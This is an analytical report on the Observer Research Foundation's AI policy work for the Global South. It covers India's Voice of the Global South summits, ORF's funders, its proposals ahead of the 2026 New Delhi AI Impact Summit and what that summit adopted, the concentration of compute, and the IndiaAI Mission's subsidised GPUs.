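# The Observer Research Foundation on AI and the Global South

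## ORF and India's diplomacy for the Global South

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi. Its staff write on foreign policy, economics, security and technology, and many have recently written about artificial intelligence. Much of that work shares the premise that a few countries and companies own the strongest AI systems and write the rules for them, and that developing countries should have more of the systems and more say in the rules.

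ORF began in 1990, when India was moving towards a more open economy. By its own account, reproduced in ARCH India's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*, it brought leading economists and policymakers together for the first time to present an agenda for economic reform. Foreign affairs became more important to ORF later. The World Economic Forum's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)* lists better domestic policymaking among its aims, along with a wish to "give direction to Indian foreign policy". Samir Saran is president and a trustee, according to ORF. The think tank has two affiliates abroad, ORF America in Washington and ORF Middle East in Dubai. ORF America posts its annual reports, tax forms and audited accounts for 2021 to 2024 under *Annual Report and Financial Statements*.

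ORF attaches a notice to its articles saying that the views in them are the authors' own. So ORF doesn't have a position on AI the way a political party has a platform, and two of its writers can contradict each other. The notice also lets ORF publish an argument without having to answer for it.

In this work, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. "Digital public infrastructure" (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. The usual examples are India's biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar, and its payment system, UPI. "Sovereign AI" means a country's ability to develop, deploy and govern AI according to its own priorities, whether on domestic machines or trusted foreign ones. This definition is broad, since a government that rents all its chips from abroad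 could still meet it.

The "Global South" is the hardest of the four to define. It is a loose and contested name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and some ORF writers include the rich Gulf states. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Raisina Dialogue in March 2026 that the term is more than a diplomatic label and stands for a shared emotion and solidarity among countries with similar histories, according to Business Today's *S Jaishankar explains Global South* (2026). Defining the group by sentiment leaves its membership open, and in practice whoever convenes the meeting decides who belongs.

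### The Voice of the Global South summits

India has held the Voice of the Global South Summit three times, always online. The first ran on 12 and 13 January 2023, six weeks after India took over the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *1st Voice of Global South Summit 2023* records 125 participating countries, seven of them in Europe. The full list, in the High Commission of India, Accra's *Summary of Deliberations* (2023), includes no G20 member apart from India, so China, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia are all absent. India was gathering the views of countries outside the G20 to bring them to the group, and participants used one session to make suggestions for its presidency.

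That summary mentions technology but not AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered other governments India's experience with biometric identification, digital public goods and digital governance. He also announced five initiatives, including scholarships, a science and technology initiative and a Global South Centre of Excellence. In *Prime Minister Shri Narendra Modi's Opening Remarks* at the closing session, Modi (2023) said the centre would study development solutions in one country that others could adopt, and gave India's digital public goods as his example.

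The second summit took place on 17 November 2023, near the end of the G20 presidency, and India used it to report back on what the G20 had agreed, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *2nd Voice of Global South Summit 2023*. This time Modi mentioned AI, saying in *Text of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's opening remarks* that new technology should not become a new source of distance between North and South, and that it should be used responsibly in the age of AI. The Embassy of India, Cairo's *Chair's summary* (2023) includes neither point. Its technology section calls for fairer access to the digital economy and praises DPI but does not mention AI.

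The Centre of Excellence opened that morning under the name DAKSHIN, as Modi told the other leaders in *Prime Minister Narendra Modi's opening remarks at Session 2*. Its host is the Research and Information System for Developing Countries, a policy institute under the foreign ministry, and ORF does not run it.

The third summit, on 17 August 2024, drew 123 countries. Jaishankar confirmed afterwards that India had not invited China or Pakistan (LatestLY, *123 Countries Joined Voice of Global South Summit; China, Pakistan Not Invited*). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *Chair's Summary* (2024) has twenty numbered paragraphs but mentions AI in only one sentence, which says that information technology ministers discussed how DPI and "responsible and accessible" AI tools might improve public services, production and growth. Modi proposed a Global Development Compact with technology sharing as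 one of its four parts. He also reported agreements with 12 partners to share the "India Stack", India's package of identity, payment and data systems, and a Social Impact Fund to spread DPI, to which India would give an initial US$25 million (PMIndia, *PM's opening remarks at the Inaugural Leaders' Session*).

The fund looks more like a G20 project that the Voice summits publicised than one they started, because Modi asked G20 members to contribute to it. ThePrint traces the proposal to the second Voice summit, while NBM&CW's *PM launches social impact fund for digital public infrastructure in global south* places the launch at a virtual G20 summit. Both accounts can be true, since the two meetings were five days apart in November 2023.

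On AI, the summit series produced a warning from Modi and a sentence from the ministers, but no commitment on models, chips or computing power. It wasn't designed to produce one. Gateway House, another Indian think tank, pointed out that the third summit aimed for neither an agreed document nor a set of deliverables. The series' technological content was DPI, with India as the exporter. Politically, India used the series to claim to speak for developing countries, a role for which Deccan Herald's *Is India emerging as the voice of Global South* names China, Brazil and South Africa as rivals.

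The public record shows no fourth summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs listed only three on an index page last updated on 19 May 2026, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no later one. India has pressed the same case elsewhere. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and, in September, the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. At the BRICS summit, Modi said that the Global South must become a "rule shaper", according to The Hitavada's *Global South must be 'rule shaper'* (2026), and warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals", according to *BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026). Xi Jinping was present for both speeches, whereas the coalition that met in 2024 had done so without China.

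ORF has no visible formal role in the Voice series. The foreign ministry's pages and the three official summaries list ministers as chairs of the sessions and do not mention the think tank. ORF is connected to the summits by a shared agenda and its writers' commentary. Its formal partnership with the foreign ministry is on the Raisina Dialogue, an annual foreign policy conference in New Delhi that the two organise together.

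### Think20 and the 2023 brief on AI

ORF held an official position during India's G20 presidency as the secretariat of Think20 (T20), the group of think tanks that advises each presidency. It ran task forces and handled policy briefs from outside authors, many of whom had no other tie to ORF.

One such brief, *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance* (2023), is the clearest early statement of the case that ORF's own writers later made about AI. Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman, who wrote it, worked at a South African data policy group, the World Benchmarking Alliance and the Middle East Institute in Washington. They argue that for decades, common technical standards gave poorer countries access to technology and knowledge, even if policies designed for the North often fitted them badly. Now China, the European Union and the United States, which they call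 the "AI Big Three", compete to spread their own standards and values beyond their borders, and other countries face a patchwork of rules that were not written with their development in mind.

The authors argue that existing institutions do not fix this. They identify a strength and a weakness in each of nine institutions and groups. The United Nations has global reach and legitimacy but cannot enforce anything. The OECD has the research staff, but its members are mostly rich economies. The Partnership on AI brings companies and civil society together but depends on voluntary commitments. Experts from the Global South also complain that nobody consults them on what counts as an AI risk, and ideas that work in one society may fail in another.

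Countries that already have digital infrastructure, investors and inventors will get most of the benefits from AI, and the gap will widen between economies that depend on capital and those that depend on labour and natural resources. Ahmed and colleagues also consider the Global South potentially more vulnerable to the harms because of systemic constraints, including a long history of marginalisation.

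They wanted the G20 to set up a coordinating committee for the governance of AI and data, an idea already under discussion. The committee would include countries outside the G20 and regional bodies such as the African Union Commission, ASEAN and Mercosur. Its Global South Working Group would pay for research partnerships, scholarships and technical help. A Global AI Knowledge Hub would share research and good practice, and the committee would also arrange technology transfer and finance for DPI.

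The brief's diagnosis is stronger than its remedy. Ahmed and colleagues want the G20 to lead the reform, though they acknowledge that it has limited ability to enforce policies across its members. They argue that the G20 has built working arrangements before, on financial stability and corporate tax avoidance. Those are fair precedents, but in both cases the large economies wanted the result for their own benefit. It is less obvious why the United States or China would want a committee to dilute their influence over AI. The brief mostly requests seats, forums and training, without costing its proposals or setting a target for computing power.

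The G20 did not create the committee. In their New Delhi declaration of September 2023, the leaders reaffirmed the AI principles they had adopted in 2019, which Ahmed and colleagues had faulted for giving little thought to distribution. The African Union became a permanent member that month, which partly met the demand for representation, though the decision was not specifically about AI.

### Who pays for ORF

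Critics say that ORF stands too close to the Indian government and to one very large company. The best evidence on this comes from ORF itself, which publishes its donors quarter by quarter in the Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received* and *Foreign contributions received*. In the twelve months to March 2025, the latest such year that both lists cover, the entries add up to about ₹55.4 crore, or roughly US$6.6 million (a crore is ten million). The largest donors that year, with the foreign ministry and the technology companies for comparison, were:

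| Donor, April 2024 to March 2025 | ₹ crore | Share of declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 22.5 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India (Saudi state oil company) | 8.5 | 15% |
| Gates Foundation | 4.2 | 8% |
| Google, Microsoft and Facebook India together | 1.7 | 3% |
| India's foreign ministry | 1.6 | 3% |

Reliance is a conglomerate with businesses from oil refining to Jio, India's largest mobile network. Its contribution differs from the others in type as well as amount. ORF lists it as core funding and general grant, which can be spent on salaries, rent and whatever ORF's managers think important, while every other domestic contribution that year is marked as project funding. Losing Reliance would therefore threaten the whole institution rather than a single project.

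The foreign ministry's share was larger the year before, at about ₹5.2 crore between April 2023 and March 2024. That was the highest for any April-to-March year in lists that go back to 2016, and those months cover most of India's G20 presidency. A link to ORF's T20 work seems likely, but it is a guess because ORF does not name the projects.

ORF's foreign funding has also become more concentrated since then. In the year to March 2026, the Gates Foundation supplied about ₹19 crore of the ₹29.5 crore that ORF received from abroad. One of its grants to ORF, of US$2.18 million, was for collaboration across the Global South on the UN's development goals, according to the Gates Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2021). Another, of US$2 million, was to "champion" several priorities including DPI, according to the Gates Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2024). So when an ORF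 author recommends DPI to other developing countries, both the Indian government and one of ORF's largest funders already favour that conclusion.

The lists seem reliable where an outsider can check them. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* records US$500,000 over two years from 2024 and US$50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion. ORF reports two payments from MacArthur of about US$250,000 each, in September 2024 and August 2025, and one of about US$50,000 in February 2026.

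The complaint about Reliance goes back to at least March 2019, when the magazine The Caravan ran an article on the company's influence on ORF, cited in MDWiki's *Observer Research Foundation*. A blunter version appeared on the blog Counterview (2024), after Al Jazeera reported that the Indian government had turned to ORF for its own democracy ranking following poor scores from foreign institutes. The blogger says that Reliance owns 65% of ORF, but probably confused ownership with funding, since a foundation run by trustees has no shares and the figure is close to Reliance's share of domestic donations. ORF has also faced accusations over Chinese funding. Singh reported in *ORF too got China fund* (June 2020) that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata had given ORF ₹1.76 crore in 2016 and 2017, citing figures from ORF's website.

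ORF responds that it discloses all this and that it is independent and nonpartisan, a description its funders repeat. Disclosure answers the charge of secrecy, but it cannot show whether a writer softened a paragraph. ORF's donors have included Lockheed Martin, the US State Department and a Chinese consulate, so it is hard to call it the mouthpiece of any single funder. Its closeness to government is less visible in its accounts than in their joint work on the Raisina Dialogue, the T20 secretariat and events with Indian embassies. ORF also holds events with the Reliance Foundation, Reliance's charitable arm.

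The interests at stake in ORF's AI work are fairly easy to trace. An India-led campaign for developing countries to have more compute gives India's foreign ministry a cause and suits Reliance, which is building AI data centres. These interests are a reason to look harder at what ORF's papers leave out, especially about Indian companies and Indian policy, but they don't affect whether a university in Nairobi can afford the chips it needs.

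## What ORF proposed before the New Delhi AI summit, and what followed

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth global AI summit, after meetings in Britain, South Korea and France, and the first in a developing country. ORF and its partners held 22 preparatory events between August 2025 and January 2026. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) condensed the discussions into seven themes and seven recommendations, with an annex on the main points of each event.

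The report summarizes conversations. ORF and its partners chose the topics and the guests, and ORF's staff decided what to write down. The report describes "emphatic" and "resounding" agreement, but it omits how many people attended, who made which proposal and who objected. It is therefore decent evidence of what ORF and its guests wanted on the summit's agenda, but much weaker evidence of what developing countries want. Eight of the events took place in India, four in Africa, three in the Gulf and seven in Europe or the United States. None took place in Latin America or South-East Asia. India's foreign ministry or its diplomats were partners in four of the events.

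ORF had a way into the official process. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists ORF's Johannesburg roundtable among the preparatory events for two of the summit's seven working groups, those on inclusion and on "democratising AI resources". But ORF had picked its themes to match the summit's, so an idea that appears in both ORF's work and the summit's may have started with the government.

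### Two funds and a forum

At a roundtable in Cairo on 3 November 2025, participants proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund. They wanted to stop rich countries and established companies from monopolising compute and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Yadav and colleagues describe both funds in one sentence, without giving their size, donors or a rule for who gets the money, so what the funds would pay for is partly guesswork. The first would presumably cover chips, data centres or rented computing time, and the second would cover data and models in languages that companies neglect.

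The United Nations has proposed a more definite version. In New Delhi, its secretary-general called for a US$3 billion Global Fund for AI to finance skills, data capacity and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. An earlier UN report had listed the idea among voluntary financing options, so this fund too would depend on donors.

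How such a fund is spent matters as much as its size. A national data centre gives a country some control, but its chips age quickly and it may not have enough users. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres in a summit session on funding compute and preferred to spend more on open-source software and data governance. Another panellist, Vilas Dhar, likened "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics and said that institutions would have to intervene.

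The Johannesburg roundtable, ten days after Cairo, proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators use the board to watch for risks, agree on standards and review how well members apply them. The board has no legal power, and members enforce the standards in their own countries. An AI version would presumably agree on what developers must disclose and publicly name countries that fell short.

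The Financial Stability Board works as well as it does because its members supervise the world's largest banks. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) answer to the United States or China, so a forum without those two countries could ask for information but not compel it. Participants in the same roundtable had complained that competition between American and Chinese AI was pushing other countries to the margins, and Yadav and colleagues do not explain why either country would join. Their seven recommendations include neither the forum nor the two funds.

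### Data rules and coalitions

Yadav and colleagues object that foreign companies train models on data generated by people in developing countries, while most of the profit and strategic advantage ends up abroad. They recommend local data protection laws that specify what consent a company needs before it trains a model on personal data, along with rules for newer forms of data such as synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

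Such laws would help individuals more than countries. Even when people consent freely to the use of their data, the resulting model can still belong to a company in California. Much of the text used to train language models is also public writing rather than personal data in the ordinary sense. To keep more of the value at home, a government would need further measures, such as licence fees, shared ownership or a duty to give local researchers access. The report includes none of these. It also doesn't say how a small country would enforce its consent rules against a company with no office there.

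The report recommends that "tech middle powers" form coalitions with other developing countries. Middle powers here are states other than the United States and China that have real technological or diplomatic weight, such as India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Yadav and colleagues argue that either the United States or China could hold back innovation elsewhere, because the United States tends to control the upper end of advanced computing and China largely controls the critical minerals that electronics need. Coalition members would develop applications together, set standards and make their supply chains less fragile.

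India has tried something similar before, in a programme that linked universities and hospitals with African institutions for teaching and telemedicine. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the programme strengthened technical ties and transferred some technology, but it ran late, left partners unsure of their roles and became bureaucratic because of its top-down structure. An AI coalition would have to move faster, and ORF's report proposes no secretariat, budget or entry rule for one.

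### Local languages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it in English. If a language has plenty of writing online, the model learns its words and idioms from many contexts, along with the facts that its speakers record. The model has less text to learn from in other languages. Bangla has 242 million speakers, but so little of it is online that engineers class it as a "low-resource" language, according to BehanBox. South Asia has more than 650 languages, most with no computational resources at all, according to the same article.

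A model can answer in Bangla because it can carry over some knowledge from English, but this transfer also causes some of the worst errors. Charukeshi Bhatt, in an essay for the Carnegie India collection *For People, Planet, and Progress* by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), argues that a model with too little exposure to a language fills the gaps with patterns from the languages best represented in its training data. The answer reads fluently, so a farmer asking about a local crop, or a tenant asking about local law, may have no way to tell that it is wrong.

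The gap shows up in tests. ThePrint reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 45% on a human-curated benchmark in 11 Indic languages. That is a poor result, but without a score on the same questions in English, it is unclear how much of it is due to language and how much to the difficulty of the questions. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and ThePrint notes that newer models and better datasets have narrowed the gap.

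ORF's report says little about how to fix this. Apart from the Multilingual AI Fund, it only calls for culturally relevant training data and notes that the Cairo meeting discussed local-language AI. None of its seven recommendations is about language.

Bhatt's essay suggests what the fund would have to pay for. Bhatt points out that a dataset is the end product of a long process, whereas policymakers usually treat inclusion as a shortage of datasets. The essay asks who produces the language, who digitises it and who takes part. Some languages have no writing system, and some have several. Others depend on tone, which matters because many people will speak to AI systems rather than type. Where text exists, it often comes from laws and government documents, and ethnographic research in Africa found that native speakers felt this kind of language was alien in everyday use. Bhatt therefore wants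 local language centres where speakers, teachers and specialists document everyday speech, with long-term pay for those who label and check the data. One model is Masakhane, an African project in which researchers and native speakers build datasets together.

These are mostly running costs, which a single grant for a dataset wouldn't cover. Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports, for example, that when the Indian organisation Karya collects speech, it looks for speakers of different genders, ages and occupations, since an engineer and a farmer use the same language differently. The magazine also quotes Chameli, who fears that Hindi and Santhali, itself a minority language, will erase a smaller language because young people find those two easier to use digitally. A fund that ranked languages by number of speakers could therefore speed up the loss of the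 smallest ones.

The summit's main result on language was a pledge by thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI. They agreed to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in underrepresented languages, one of two pledges in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind, though it isn't binding. Better tests would show buyers which models fail in Gujarati and might embarrass developers into improving them. But better tests wouldn't fund recordings of Gujarati speech for training, which is closer to what the Cairo fund was for.

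### Skills

The report's case on skills is more developed. At ORF's event in Odisha, participants said that how quickly people and institutions can adapt was a bigger problem than job losses. The Barcelona panels wanted "hybrid" talent, people who know a field and have a working understanding of AI, instead of ever more specialised engineers. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend short AI courses within vocational training, programmes across sectors and substantial investment in teachers. They warn that a narrow definition of "AI talent" shuts out experts in health, agriculture and public services.

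This is probably the right emphasis for countries that will mostly use models built elsewhere. An agronomist can spot bad planting advice that a programmer would miss, and a nurse can judge whether a diagnostic tool suits the clinic. ORF's event in Kolkata applied the same reasoning to schools, calling for cheap tools that work offline and for teachers to help design them. ORF's commentary that December also covered the topic, in a piece by Arya Roy Bardhan on upskilling India. It also included a more technical piece by Prateek Tripathi on weight-sparse transformers, which are language models with most of their internal connections set to zero.

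The recommendation has no budget, no target for how many people to train, and no plan for what happens to them afterwards. Participants at several events favoured arrangements for skilled workers to move between countries, which would suit the workers but could leave the places that paid for their training short of skilled people.

### DPI as a base for AI, and India as the testing ground

The report's most distinctive argument links AI to digital public infrastructure (DPI). Speakers at a Dubai roundtable in January 2026 said that every layer of DPI generates the structured, high-quality data that AI models need. AI can in turn improve DPI, for example by detecting payment fraud or letting people use identity services by voice. Yadav and colleagues add that proprietary platforms don't share their data and concentrate the market, whereas shared infrastructure would let small local firms build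 AI on equal terms with large ones.

This is plausible for some purposes. A bank, for example, needs payment records to train a fraud detector. But payment records contain almost no language, and an identity database is no help in training a model to use Santhali. DPI could support useful local prediction tools while doing little to close the language gap that the Multilingual AI Fund was supposed to address.

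Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) object to DPI itself in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, written a month before the summit for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that people have often found these supposedly open systems closed and inscrutable, that the systems enable surveillance, and that automated welfare decisions have denied people benefits with little accountability. They also dispute the point about competition, because Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe dominate UPI even though it is an open payment protocol.

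ORF's report addresses the privacy objection in half a sentence, saying that "robust consent and data-sharing mechanisms" should support the use of DPI data. Consent is a weak safeguard for essential services, because someone who needs a digital identity to collect a food ration can't easily refuse. The report doesn't address the objection about exclusion. On competition, UPI's experience counts against the promise of an equal footing, although users can switch between apps on a shared payment system far more easily than between closed ones.

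The report then suggests that India, with its many languages, large population and varied industries, could become the world's "use-case capital" and export solutions that have worked at home, "rather than competing in a frontier model race it need not win". Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, writing in the collection by Singh and colleagues, offer some early support for this with the example of Adalat AI, an Indian tool for courtrooms that users in Africa are now piloting. They attribute its prospects there to a shared common-law history and modest resource needs.

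Deshmukh and colleagues see the strategy as a way of offering India's population to foreign companies. They ask whether Indian start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of the firms that own the models and the computing power. Their criticism points to a conflict between two recommendations in ORF's report. In one, ORF objects that data from developing countries trains other people's models, and in the other it offers India's vast user base as a testbed. The two could be compatible if Indian firms or public bodies kept the data and the lessons from the tests, but the report does not require this.

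### What the summit adopted

The official Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is short and entirely voluntary. It refers to several separate initiatives, and companies and working groups produced further texts. Compared with ORF's report, the outcome looks like this:

| Proposal in ORF's report | Outcome in New Delhi | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Infrastructure Fund | Support for affordable access, and a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Softened, with no fund |
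| Multilingual AI Fund | No mention of languages in the Declaration; a company pledge on testing; a proposed inclusion alliance that covers languages | Softened, outside the Declaration |
| AI Transparency Forum | A company pledge to publish anonymised data on how people use AI | Forum absent |
| Consent rules for training data | No mention of data or consent in the Declaration | Absent |
| Training and reskilling | Voluntary principles and a playbook | Adopted in general terms |
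| Middle-power coalitions | General support for cooperation | Absent |
| DPI as a base for AI | "Robust digital infrastructure", with no mention of DPI | Softened |
| Sharing of proven uses | Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of case studies | Adopted |
| Energy and water planning | Voluntary principles on efficiency, and an infrastructure playbook | Softened |
| Flexible rules centred on trust | Industry-led voluntary measures and a Trusted AI Commons | Largely adopted |

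The summit's outcomes kept the ideas that cost governments little. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists twelve documents from the summit, and none of their titles refers to a fund. The company pledge on usage data, described in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), could help researchers study jobs and productivity. But it covers how people use the systems, not how companies build them, and the companies choose what to publish. ORF had also called in its report for planning standards that tie new data centres to local supplies of power and water. Efficiency alone doesn't meet that request, because an efficient data centre can still strain the water supply in a dry district.

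The governments mostly "take note of" the attached initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing it. The Declaration has 92 signatories, but only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, according to Singh and colleagues, and 24 endorsed the principles on skills, according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026).

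Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* calls the Declaration's commitments "operationally thin". The African policy institute objects that the text does little to resolve shortages of infrastructure, compute and capital, and that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers. By comparison, the 2025 Paris summit produced US$400 million for a public-interest AI initiative and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact. The institute also writes that the signatories committed to frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border DPI, but the official text contains no such commitment.

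The official list of signatories has 90 countries, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Forty-five of the 90 are in the Global South if one counts China, three Gulf states and four Central Asian ones, or 37 without those eight. Research ICT Africa gives the Global South 75% of the signatories and the North 35%, which adds up to 110%. Twelve of the 90 countries are African. Nigeria is not on the list, although it co-chaired the working group on inclusion. Neither is South Africa, which ORF's report had named as a potential leader of the middle-power coalitions.

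Deshmukh and colleagues had predicted in January that "democratisation" might come to mean only a harmless promise of access that left the distribution of power unchanged. The Declaration fits that prediction. Its passage on AI resources deals with affordability and access, and the text never mentions the concentration of chips, data or models in a few companies.

In return, India got a broad set of signatories. The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the Paris statement, signed in New Delhi alongside China and Russia. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India takes this as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. India did set the topics, but the terms had to suit the United States, which declared at the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI. The United States would probably not have signed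 if the summit had created a forum that could demand disclosure from American companies.

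## Who holds compute and capital, and what leverage users give

The New Delhi summit did not change where the world's chips and capital are held. In the July 2026 issue of ORF Global Quarterly, Siddharth Yadav, a technology fellow at ORF Middle East, argues that the parts of AI that need the most money and expertise are concentrated in a few countries, while the use of AI has spread across the Global South. Yadav argues that this spread could give developing countries some bargaining power.

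### Research, chips, money and rules

AI research is spread more widely across countries than the development of notable models. China publishes 17.8% of the world's AI papers, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Yadav cites. But the United States and China release most of the notable models, and no other country has more than a low single-digit share. Yadav concludes that taking part in research does not by itself produce frontier capability.

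Infrastructure is more concentrated. American data centres drew about 31 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects that to roughly double by 2027. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity under construction in September 2025, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute. Almost all of the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. The Gulf states don't fit a simple division between North and South. Yadav counts them among the holders of compute because they have money and energy, but they still depend on American chips and operators.

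Corporate investment in AI reached US$581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before, according to the AI Index. Private investment made up US$344.7 billion of that, and 83% of it (US$285.9 billion) went to the United States. StartupList Africa counts US$803 million raised by African AI start-ups since 2019, about as much as American ones raised per day in 2025.

India's main public programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has US$1.25 billion over five years. Its annual average of US$0.25 billion is about 0.04% of the corporate total. Comparing a public budget with private spending exaggerates India's weakness, since Google alone is putting US$15 billion into a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, twelve times the mission's five-year budget. But Google will decide how to use that hub, whereas the government sets the terms for the mission's chips.

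Rules have also fragmented. The European Union has a binding AI law but has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, the United States has turned to deregulation, and China combines targeted rules with state-led investment. Governments in the Global South have mostly focused on keeping control of data and storing it at home. Yadav says they also gain influence by hosting summits, though the New Delhi Declaration showed the limits of this influence.

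### The leverage argument

ORF made an earlier form of this case in December 2021. Ray (2021), in *Common but Different Futures*, argued that a few mostly Western countries would collect the benefits of AI while its emissions added to a climate problem that hurts poorer countries most. Trisha Ray suggested applying a principle from the climate talks, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which asks more of the countries that have emitted more and can afford more. That was an appeal to fairness. Yadav's argument is about power:

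1. A few companies in a few countries supply the strongest models.
2. More and more of their users live in the Global South.
3. The companies want those markets and have reason to adapt their products to local languages, prices and conditions.
4. Governments there can therefore ask for something in return, such as better access to models and compute, or a say in the rules.

The claim about users mostly holds up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said India has about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, TechCrunch reported in February 2026. Yadav's list of the fastest-growing markets is weaker because it relies on a marketing firm. A Microsoft report cited by Brookings found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, against 14.1% in the South. The South has 88% of the world's population by Brookings' count, and if it has the same share of working-age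 people, it has about four-fifths of AI users. The 88% figure probably includes China, whose users give India or Brazil no leverage over an American company.

It is harder to turn users into bargaining power. A market with few sellers usually favours the sellers. Yadav also concedes that revenue per user and business spending are higher in North America and Europe, and will probably stay so for some time. Users who pay nothing still use the company's computing time. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of a cheap paid plan, and Google made a similar offer through Reliance's Jio. The companies evidently want Indian users badly, but these were marketing offers that gave the Indian government no chips or rights.

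A buyer also needs to be able to refuse to buy. Brazil could do so in 2001, when it threatened to have a state laboratory copy HIV drugs unless Merck and Roche cut their prices, and both companies did. Brazil's health ministry bought for the whole country, and the laboratory already made other HIV drugs. Developing countries have no joint buyer for AI, and a government that blocked ChatGPT tomorrow would mainly hurt its own citizens. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest equivalent to Brazil's laboratory, but Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. Yadav lists several sources of leverage but admits that "none of it is yet converted into outcomes".

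Pooling orders would be a more modest way to bargain. At the New Delhi summit, Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance suggested combining demand to get better prices from cloud companies, according to Digital Watch. At the same session, the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau said Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and can get about 5% of that. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of chip used for AI, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.) Gitau said having this figure made it possible to negotiate with the UN Development Programme over 1.5 million hours.

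The estimate of 2.5 million hours is surprisingly small, since about 285 chips running all year would supply it. It must cover a narrow group of users, such as researchers and start-ups, or leave out a lot of demand. For that group, though, it looks as if a single donor could achieve compute equity (enough compute on affordable and dependable terms).

### India's subsidised chips

Outside the Gulf, the IndiaAI Mission is the most developed attempt in the South to provide public compute. Yadav puts its supply at about 34,000 GPUs, but the count had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). At the February summit, India's technology minister promised another 20,000 within weeks (Digital India, 2026). In October, officials described a bidding round for 10,000.

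Private companies, not the government, own most of these chips. The companies house them and bid to rent them out by the hour. Start-ups, small firms, universities and public bodies apply through an online portal, and officials consider whether they are eligible, how many hours they want and how much subsidy they need. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, reports one consultant's estimate that the subsidy typically covers 40% to 60% of the cost.

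The government advertises a price of about ₹65 (under a dollar) per GPU hour. The average winning bid in the first three rounds was nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), so ₹65 looks like an average after the subsidy. Bids for Nvidia's H100, a chip suited to training large models, were around ₹140, so anyone who needs one will probably pay more than the advertised price. The government is also considering taking a 1% to 2% stake in the start-up Sarvam AI in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

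So far, much of the capacity has stood idle. In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use, and blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. According to figures that veda.ng credits to the Economic Times, the mission had assigned 12,638 of the 33,099 GPUs committed, and users were running 7,418.

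By August the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running day and night would use up those hours in about ten days. The total may leave out large blocks of chips reserved for companies building foundation models, so actual use could be much higher. But in October a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

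This is the "white elephant" problem that Martin Tisné raised at the summit, though idle chips don't prove that India has too many. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the available GPUs are better for running models than for training frontier ones, and that an earlier public AI supercomputer had suffered outages. The consultant complained that leases are limited to seven days, which is a risk for a company in the middle of adapting a model. A start-up may well be unable to get the right chips for long enough, even while thousands of others sit unused.

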